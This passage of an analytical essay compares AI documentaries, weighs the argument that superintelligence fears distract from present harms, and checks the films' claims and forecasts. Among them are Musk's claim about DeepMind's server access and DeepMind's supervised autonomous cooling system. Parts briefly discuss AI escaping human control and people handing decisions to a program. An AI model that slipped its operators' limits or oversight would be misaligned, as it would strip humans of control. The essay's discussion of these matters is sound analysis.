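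Schei is mainly concerned with who owns AI. The first questions in IDFA's description of her film include "Who will control this technology?" Google's drone contract, the cameras in Xinjiang and Sutskever's plans belong in one film because each gives a company or a government power over people who have little chance to refuse. In the film, AGI is the largest prize in a contest for power that has already started, so viewers can worry about the companies and governments involved without believing AGI is close.

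Schei's approach needs less speculation than Paine's, but it blurs the distinction between two dangers. Tegmark says AI will amplify the goals of whoever controls it, while Sutskever's highway remark is about machines that are no longer under anyone's control. If Tegmark is right, the danger comes from identifiable people, so courts, elections and competition law could help. They would do nothing about a machine with its own goals. Schei's call for international regulation fits her main subject well, but it is a rather poor answer to Sutskever's fear.

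### The case that superintelligence is a distraction

Many critics of AI companies think that films like Paine's do harm by dwelling on superintelligence. Their argument became prominent in 2023, when governments had begun to discuss the risk of human extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that defends taking that risk seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

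*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out the distraction argument in steps. Talk of existential risk is said to have effects such as more hype, more investment and more prominence for technology executives, and these effects are said to distract people from the harm AI is doing now. The paper identifies a gap at nearly every step. For example, talk of existential risk need not have caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and money to generative AI, and the faster development then made people worry more about existential risk. Companies also show strong concern about immediate harms, because these damage their brands. But according to the paper, executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well be a distraction.

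A related but separate criticism is that talk of doom flatters AI companies, because it implies that their products are very powerful, which may attract investors. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a harsher version of this criticism from the viewpoint of poorer countries. It argues that when wealthy parties in the global North treat extinction as the main risk, more capital flows into the digital economy and people overlook suffering that has already happened. Its example is the misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which did not need modern language models.

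Storytelling may also favour superintelligence. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one participant says that Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories", which make it easy to talk about how a general AI might go wrong. The participant adds that an easy subject isn't necessarily the greatest risk. This seems true of film, where Musk needs about 20 seconds for his anthill analogy, while explaining how a scoring program misjudges a teacher takes several minutes and requires a teacher on screen.

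The four films support the distraction argument less than one might expect. Superintelligence probably didn't crowd bias out of Paine's film, because Paine spent far more time on other present harms than on superintelligence, including a long passage on Cambridge Analytica, and still didn't cover bias. *AlphaGo* hardly mentions superintelligence and doesn't cover bias either. The omission of bias more likely depended on whom the directors knew and asked. Schei, who started from human rights, covered both superintelligence and bias.

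The best reply to the distraction argument is that many present harms and the feared future ones have the same cause, an objective that leaves something out. Even the bias Buolamwini measured can arise this way. Suppose a company tests its program on a collection in which 90 percent of the faces belong to lighter-skinned men and 10 percent to darker-skinned women. If the program gets 1 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women wrong, its overall error rate is only 4.4 percent. Engineers who aim only for high average accuracy may well sell it, because the average doesn't reflect who bears the mistakes, just as the hedge fund's score doesn't count deaths.

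On this view the teacher in Houston and the cancer machine in Russell's example belong in the same argument, and research on one could help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a different connection, arguing that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly.

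Neither reply covers everything. The cameras in Xinjiang give the authorities exactly what they want, so the harm doesn't come from a badly chosen objective, and making AI follow its owners' wishes more faithfully would make it worse. People who care mainly about surveillance therefore have good reason to doubt that research on superintelligence will help them, and the common-cause reply shouldn't be used to dismiss them.

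### Experiments on the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

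Participants saw either five news headlines with their opening texts or no headlines. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophe, another's covered its immediate harms, and a third's covered its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing existential and immediate harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these harms are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

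If the distraction claim is right, the catastrophe headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how much those headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. An asterisk means the result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

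| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31\* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12\* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14\* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36\* | +0.07\* |
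| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42\* | +0.11\* |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe. A rise of 0.25 is what you would get if one reader in four moved up a single point. For the distraction claim to look strong, six of the seven results for immediate harm would have to be negative, and only one is. In Study 1, concern about immediate harm rose. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

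The one negative result deserves more attention than the paper's title gives it. In Study 2, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harm by 0.42 points out of ten, and the corrected result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). The larger Study 3 found a small rise instead, but its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small fall remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate than their title. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than either and called the distraction claim simply untrue.

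The design also doesn't test the form of distraction that critics worry about most. Survey respondents can raise both worries at once, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this objection, arguing that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

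The five headlines take perhaps two minutes to read, while Paine's film lasts more than an hour and has music, faces, a patient in danger and clips from *The Terminator*. The film could therefore have a much larger effect, in either direction. The participants were also paid to read what they were given, while most people who watch a documentary about AI have chosen it. Paine's audience saw both kinds of danger in one sitting, which none of the groups did, so the experiments don't show how viewers weigh the two when a film leads from one to the other. A fairer test would show one group the whole film and another the same film without reel four, then ask both about jobs, surveillance and extinction a month later.

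Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think that talk of extinction mostly doesn't move people to act. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want public support for regulating AI, so they have a stake in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to favor one message over another. If they are right, Schei and Kantayya chose the more effective material, and Paine would have done better to spend more time on the surgeon who forgot how to operate.

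### The AI Doc (2026)

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father, and he asks his guests whether they would have a child now. The film is much like Paine's, but Roher had better access and interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. According to *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026), Musk agreed to take part but never appeared.

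The cast also includes many of the people Paine left out, among them Raji and Gebru, who were both in *Coded Bias*, the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao. Six of the 27 best-known speakers are women, compared with three of Paine's 29. Sutskever also appears, seven years after *iHuman*. One speaker says a future AI might see people the way freeway builders see ants, which is nearly the same comparison Musk made in Paine's film.

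According to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the film should have included more of Gebru, who appears only briefly and connects AI with what she calls "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley. Tallerico liked the film's curiosity but thought it gave too little time to programs that produce fake nude pictures or teach people how to kill themselves. He also wanted Roher to ask who would be able to afford the digital tutors and doctors that the optimists promise.

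These complaints follow from the film's structure, which Pulliam-Moore (2026) describes in his Verge review, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*. Roher starts with the pessimists, moves on to the optimists, and then turns to journalists and whistleblowers before he meets the company heads. The pessimists and optimists disagree about whether the future will be fatal or wonderful, but both assume that AI will be enormously powerful. Pulliam-Moore calls predictions of doom one of the main forms of advertising AI firms have used, and thinks the first half plays like an overlong advertisement. He finds the film much stronger in its third act, where it touches on the badly paid workers who prepare the companies' data.

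His charge is partly fair. Roher frames AI as a contest between peril and potential, which leaves little room for someone who thinks the machines are mediocre and do harm anyway. But some of the pessimists he filmed run campaigns to restrain the companies, so they are unlikely to be promoting them. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) makes the simpler objection that Roher gives the company heads equal credence without addressing their enormous financial interest in the answer. Vice made nearly the same complaint about Paine's interviewees in 2018.

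Other critics were kinder. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called the film a must-see, and 86 percent of its 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes are positive. The film earned about $1.3 million in cinemas, a little more than *Lo and Behold*.

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which opened at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*, divides the subject much as Kantayya had. Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?* contrasts Roher's technologists with Veatch's philosophers, cultural critics and historians, who trace the idea of artificial intelligence back to eugenics. Veatch also retells the story of Tay, Microsoft's racist chatbot, as a warning that Silicon Valley ignored, whereas Paine's film treats it as an accident that nobody foresaw.

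By October 2026, after a summer of hacks by AI systems, Roher was "really scared", as he told Democracy Now! in *The AI Doc* (2026). Tristan Harris, who speaks in the film and joined him for the interview, described AI development as an arms race that will change only when each side fears everyone losing more than it fears losing to the other. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology. The center told supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people can now see the film, and its page *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide and an invitation to join its movement. Three of the center's founders are interviewed in the film.

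## Which of the films' claims and forecasts were right

As of October 2026, *Lo and Behold* is ten years old and *iHuman* nearly seven, so enough time has passed to check some of the four films' forecasts. Their statements about their own time are easier to check, since many contain numbers or concern events that officials later investigated. *AlphaGo* contains few claims about anything beyond the match in Seoul, so most of the checkable claims come from *Do You Trust This Computer?* and *Lo and Behold*.

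### Paper to the sun and discs to Mars

Michal Kosinski says that people's data, printed and stacked, would reach the sun four times over, but at his own figure of 500 megabytes per person a day the stack would fall well short of that. According to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list, he takes the figure from an IBM estimate for 2012 and specifies letter-sized paper and 12-point type.

Herzog makes a similar claim in *Lo and Behold*. According to Atkinson, the claim is that a stack of CDs holding one day's internet data would reach Mars and back. Refinery29 (2016) reports the same claim about the "worldwide data flow in one single day". *VNI Complete Forecast Highlights* (2016), by the network equipment maker Cisco, gives traffic of 3.2 exabytes (3.2 billion gigabytes) a day for 2016.

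One byte stores one letter, and a single-spaced page in 12-point type holds about 3,000 letters and spaces. Mars is about 55 million kilometres away at its closest.

| | Kosinski's paper | Herzog's CDs |
|---|---|---|
| Data in one day | 7 billion people × 500 megabytes = 3.5 exabytes | 3.2 exabytes |
| One sheet or disc holds | 6,000 bytes | 700 megabytes |
| Sheets or discs needed | 583 trillion | 4.6 billion |
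| Thickness of each | 0.1 millimetres | 1.2 millimetres |
| Height of the stack | 58 million km | 5,500 km |
| Distance claimed | 600 million km | 110 million km |
| Exaggeration | about 10 times | about 20,000 times |

Kosinski's stack would get 39 percent of the way to the sun, and would need about ten days to cover the distance he gave. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2007) reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that 161 exabytes would make 12 stacks of books reaching the sun. At that rate, 3.5 exabytes would get about a quarter of the way.

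His starting figure may also be too high. The GovLab's *The Data Universe* lists 2.5 exabytes a day for 2012, the figure IBM usually gave. Process Excellence Network's *Big Data for Process Professionals* converts this to 357 megabytes a person, but then claims that each person's daily share would fill 832 DVDs, when it would fill less than a tenth of one. StatsChat's *Tracing a data factoid* (2016) noted that IBM had been repeating its claim for some time, and that whether the claim is plausible depends on what counts as creating data.

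Printing every byte as eight noughts and ones gives a result close to Kosinski's. The stack would be eight times as high and would reach the sun about three times over. Whoever first did the sum may have done it this way, but few viewers would imagine their emails and photographs printed in binary.

Herzog's mistake is much larger. His stack of CDs would be about as long as the distance from London to New York, and filling enough discs to reach Mars and back would take more than 50 years of internet traffic at the 2016 rate. Cisco (2017) expected traffic to triple by 2021, but the stack would still be only about 16,000 kilometres high. He would have been nearly right about paper. Cisco's 3.2 exabytes, printed on both sides, would make a stack of about 53 million kilometres, which is nearly enough to reach Mars, and printing on one side only would make it nearly long enough to reach Mars and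 back. The claim may have started with paper and changed to CDs in the retelling, but this is a guess.

People did produce an enormous amount of data, as both men wanted to convey. But Kosinski was warning about what data reveal, and a short list of someone's purchases can reveal more about them than a thousand hours of video.

### DeepMind's program and Google's servers

Elon Musk said that a DeepMind program had administrator-level access to Google's servers. The program helps cool Google's data centres, and Evans and Gao announced it in July 2016 in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. At that stage it only made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

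Google later let the program act by itself, and announced this on 17 August 2018, four months after Paine's premiere. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a system that directly controls the cooling under operators' supervision. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* mentions nine months of operation, which would put the start around November 2017. So when the film came out, the program was probably running some of Google's cooling without human approval, and the public did not know. Musk may have heard about this or misunderstood the earlier system.

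A program that controls a data centre's fans and pumps can't read anybody's email unless somebody also connects it to the servers that store the email. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* explains that the system checked each action twice. The program's choices first had to satisfy safety limits written by the operators. The instruction then went from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. A bad instruction that passed both checks could still have overheated the machines.

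All of this is Google's own account, and no outsider seems to have inspected the arrangement, but the design it describes is sensible. A modern AI agent that can write code and look for security holes might find a way from one part of a network to another, but a program trained to predict temperature and pressure has no means of doing so. Musk would have had a stronger argument if he had talked about why people gave up control. DeepMind's engineers said that carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort and supervision, so the company handed the decision to the program. Losing control this way is probably more common than losing it to a Trojan horse.

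Musk also says that DeepMind's system "can win at any game" and can already beat all the original Atari games. This was false in 2018. DeepMind's 2015 program, described in *Nature*, reached roughly the level of a human tester in 29 of 49 games and scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning a point. In 2020 DeepMind announced a program that beat its human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Musk's claim about Atari had come true by then, but his claim about "any game" is still too broad.

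### The flash crash, Cambridge Analytica and the open letter

Jerry Kaplan's figure of a trillion dollars for the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a fair round number. In September 2010, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that the main share indices were already down more than 4 percent that day when they fell another 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes. American shares were worth roughly $14 trillion, so the sudden fall came to between $700 billion and $850 billion.

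Kaplan leaves out that most share prices had returned to sensible levels by about three o'clock, less than half an hour after the plunge began. The indices closed about 3 percent down. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades, some of them at a penny a share. People who sold at low prices but whose trades weren't cancelled did lose money permanently, but their losses were a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars.

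The official account supports the film's explanation that "algorithms responded to algorithms", and gives a better example of a misspecified objective than any Kaplan mentions. A large investment firm wanted to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows the share index. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves, so volume soared although few new buyers had arrived. The program therefore sold faster and finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours. Whoever chose the target had assumed that heavy trading meant many willing buyers, and the program had no instructions for other conditions.

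Human dishonesty probably played a part as well. Paine's speakers don't mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders he intended to cancel, which made other traders' programs react as if prices were about to fall. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

The film's claims about Cambridge Analytica have aged worse. The British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the company, and her staff examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In October 2020 she reported to Parliament that Alexander Nix may have exaggerated when he boasted of having 4,000 or 5,000 facts about each American adult. The company's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate about anyone else, and some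 of the company's own staff doubted them.

In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Jonathan Nolan calls the Brexit campaign "another supposed client" of Cambridge Analytica. Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, found that the company had not been involved in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. Nolan also says that, "if we believe the hype", a professor at Stanford created the software. The film then cuts to Michal Kosinski, who was at Stanford, but Aleksandr Kogan of the University of Cambridge built the app that collected Facebook data for the company. Kosinski had warned about such uses.

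Denham's findings show that the company had collected the data of millions of people without proper consent, and that its claims about what it could do with the data were sales talk. They don't prove that the company had no effect in America, where it worked for Ted Cruz and Donald Trump, because she was enforcing data protection law and did not measure whether any advertisement changed anyone's vote.

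Max Tegmark's account of the open letter doesn't match the July 2015 news footage around it. His summary has some basis in the July letter, which says in passing that AI researchers should aim to benefit humanity, but it leaves out the letter's demand for a ban. His wording is closest to the Asilomar principles of January 2017, which his institute drew up after a conference in California. The first principle says that research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". He may have had that text in mind as well as the January 2015 letter.

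### The forecasts

In his film, Paine pokes fun at a 1997 newspaper headline saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. It took 19 years. Some of the film's speakers have since made predictions that proved too early.

A forecast can be wrong because the technology arrives later than predicted or works differently from how the speaker described it.

| Speaker | Forecast | Falls due | Result by October 2026 |
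|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | "We have five years" | April 2023 | Wrong in date, if he meant superintelligence |
| Ferrucci | Machines that learn to understand | 2021 to 2023 | Roughly right in date, wrong in kind |
| Barrat | Four million drivers unemployed | "Soon" | Wrong in date |
| Ng | A 40-year career only reading scans will be hard | About 2058 | Too early to judge |
| Russell | Weapons that choose their own targets are an easy step away | No date | Right that they were close, wrong so far about their scale |
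| Horvitz | Machines beyond human control | About 2083 | Too early to judge |
| Robot football researchers | Robots better than professionals | 2050 | Too early to judge |

If Musk meant that superintelligence would arrive within five years, the deadline passed in April 2023 at the latest, since the film's free weekend ended on 8 April 2018, as Live Science reported. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before the deadline, and Musk had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, as it made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and invented sources.

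Musk has since pushed back his deadline. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. The strongest models of 2026 write software and solve mathematics problems that would take specialists days, so the general direction of his forecast looks much better than it did in 2018. But no laboratory claims to have a machine that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. If Musk meant instead that people had five years to prepare, his forecast can't be tested against a date. He also said he was "one hundred percent" sure that superintelligence would come in his lifetime. That may happen, but he had no grounds for certainty.

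David Ferrucci made a more precise forecast, that machines would learn to understand within three to five years. A simple test of understanding is to ask what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. Word statistics alone barely help, because the two sentences are nearly identical. In 2018 the best programs got about 64 percent of such questions right, where guessing would get 50. By the end of 2019 a program had reached 90 percent, and by the end of 2022 anyone could ask ChatGPT to explain its answer.

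If understanding means answering such questions, Ferrucci's forecast was right and even a little cautious. He was wrong about how machines would get there. The programs that passed the test learned by predicting missing words in an enormous amount of text, which is close to the word-based approach whose limits he points out in the film. They also did not learn much like a human mind, since children learn to talk without reading billions of sentences.

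Some language models may build a model of the world anyway. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this activity, the network suggested moves that suited the altered board. Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, so the result doesn't settle whether a language model understands what a suitcase is. But it does show that a network trained on sequences can learn more than surface patterns, contrary to what Ferrucci seemed to assume.

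### Drivers, data entry and Baxter

James Barrat says of America's four million professional drivers, "They're unemployed soon." The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2018 and about 2.1 million in 2024. But Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 3,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025, and Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025.

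If each robotaxi replaces three drivers, which is the rate Barrat gives for Baxter, then 3,000 robotaxis replace 9,000 drivers, or about 0.2 percent of his four million. A fleet ten times as large would replace about 2 percent. Taxi drivers in San Francisco, where many of the robotaxis are, have more reason to worry than the national figures suggest. Driving programs have improved a great deal since 2018, so Barrat may be right in the 2030s or 2040s. But a driver who believed him and retrained in 2018 would have given up at least eight years of driving pay.

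He was also careless about the number of people doing data entry, which he put at seven million. The Bureau counted fewer than 200,000 data entry keyers in 2018, so he must have included many other office workers who type into computers as part of their jobs. The number of keyers has been falling, as he expected, but it was already falling before the film.

Rethink Robotics, the company that made Baxter, closed in October 2018, six months after Paine's film premiered. Too few factories had bought the robot. Barrat was wrong to say that Baxter could do almost anything people can do with their hands. It was slow and not very precise, and these limits, rather than its price or stamina, kept factories from buying it.

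### Radiologists

Nobody will know until about 2058 whether Andrew Ng was right about a 40-year career spent "just reading images". His remark was far more careful than Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because programs would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists that year. Vacancies were at record levels, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology.

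Most of those programs do one task, such as finding a bleed in the brain, and they often work less well on scans from a hospital they weren't trained on. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to order. One study that Mousa cites found that they spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. When reading gets faster and cheaper, doctors may also order more scans, which could keep radiologists as busy as before.

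This explanation has a limit. Demand for scans can't double forever, and a program that reads every kind of scan better than a person would leave radiologists with much less to do. Ng's qualification "just reading images" allows for both outcomes, and the first eight years of a long career are weak evidence about its last ten.

### Autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell tells Paine that it is "a very easy step" from a remotely piloted drone to one that chooses its own targets. The war in Ukraine has become the main test of this claim. Drones cause most of the casualties there, by many Ukrainian estimates, but nearly all the drones have human pilots. In the most common form of autonomy, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. These drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition,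 because a person has chosen the target.

Some have probably gone further. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anybody. A Ukrainian company told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had found and struck targets by themselves on a small scale. So Russell was right that the step was technically easy. Armies have been slower to take it than he feared, partly because software still misidentifies targets and cheap drones flown by ordinary pilots work well.

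Russell's stronger argument in the film is that with autonomous weapons, the number of trained people no longer limits the size of an attack. The Wall Street Journal described the beginning of this in September 2025, in a report on a Ukrainian system called Swarmer. It lets one crew send out a scouting drone and two bombers, which work out between themselves when to strike after soldiers have chosen the target area. Such a mission takes three people with the software and would take nine without it. That is still a long way from one person launching as many drones as money allows, as Russell described.

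His prediction that a person in such a battle would survive for only seconds has not come true, even within the zone of several kilometres along the front that drones watch constantly. Soldiers there hide underground and move in small groups. But drones steered by people have killed civilians in large numbers. In May 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian pilots, who could see whom they were attacking, had hunted civilians in and around Kherson, and it called the killings a crime against humanity.

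In Paine's film, Sean Gourley mentions an American promise not to build fully autonomous weapons, but that promise was not a rule. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials, and does not ban such weapons.

Russell and Tegmark wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but there was still no treaty in early October 2026. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons that requires consensus, so a single military power can block a decision. The UN secretary-general asked for a treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia against, for a resolution that required only further talks. The convention's next review conference was due in November 2026.

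### Forecasts for 2050 and beyond

A group at Carnegie Mellon believes that robots will surpass professional footballers by 2050, according to Green Bank Observatory's *Werner Herzog's internet doc Lo and Behold is a must-see for anyone* (2016). This resembles the aim of RoboCup, the international robot football competition, whose founders want a team of humanoid robots to beat the World Cup holders under normal rules by the middle of the century. The robots Herzog filmed could not meet that aim because they are not humanoid; they run on wheels and are about the size of a saucepan.

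Humanoid robot teams still play football poorly. In June 2025 four university teams held three-a-side matches in Beijing with no human control. The final ended 5–3, but the players moved slowly and kept falling over, and staff carried two of them off on stretchers. The researchers have 24 years left to reach their goal. The main difficulty is physical, rather than the rules of football, since a robot has to run for 90 minutes, get up after a tackle and avoid injuring anyone.

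Eric Horvitz's forecast, which compares AI with the Wright brothers' plane, has the longest timescale. He says the plane at Kitty Hawk stayed up for a minute and twenty seconds, but the longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and the first lasted 12. He is right that the jumbo jet came 65 years later, and the same interval from the film's release would end around 2083. The comparison gives no reason to think AI will take as long as aircraft did, and several people in the film expect it to take far less time.
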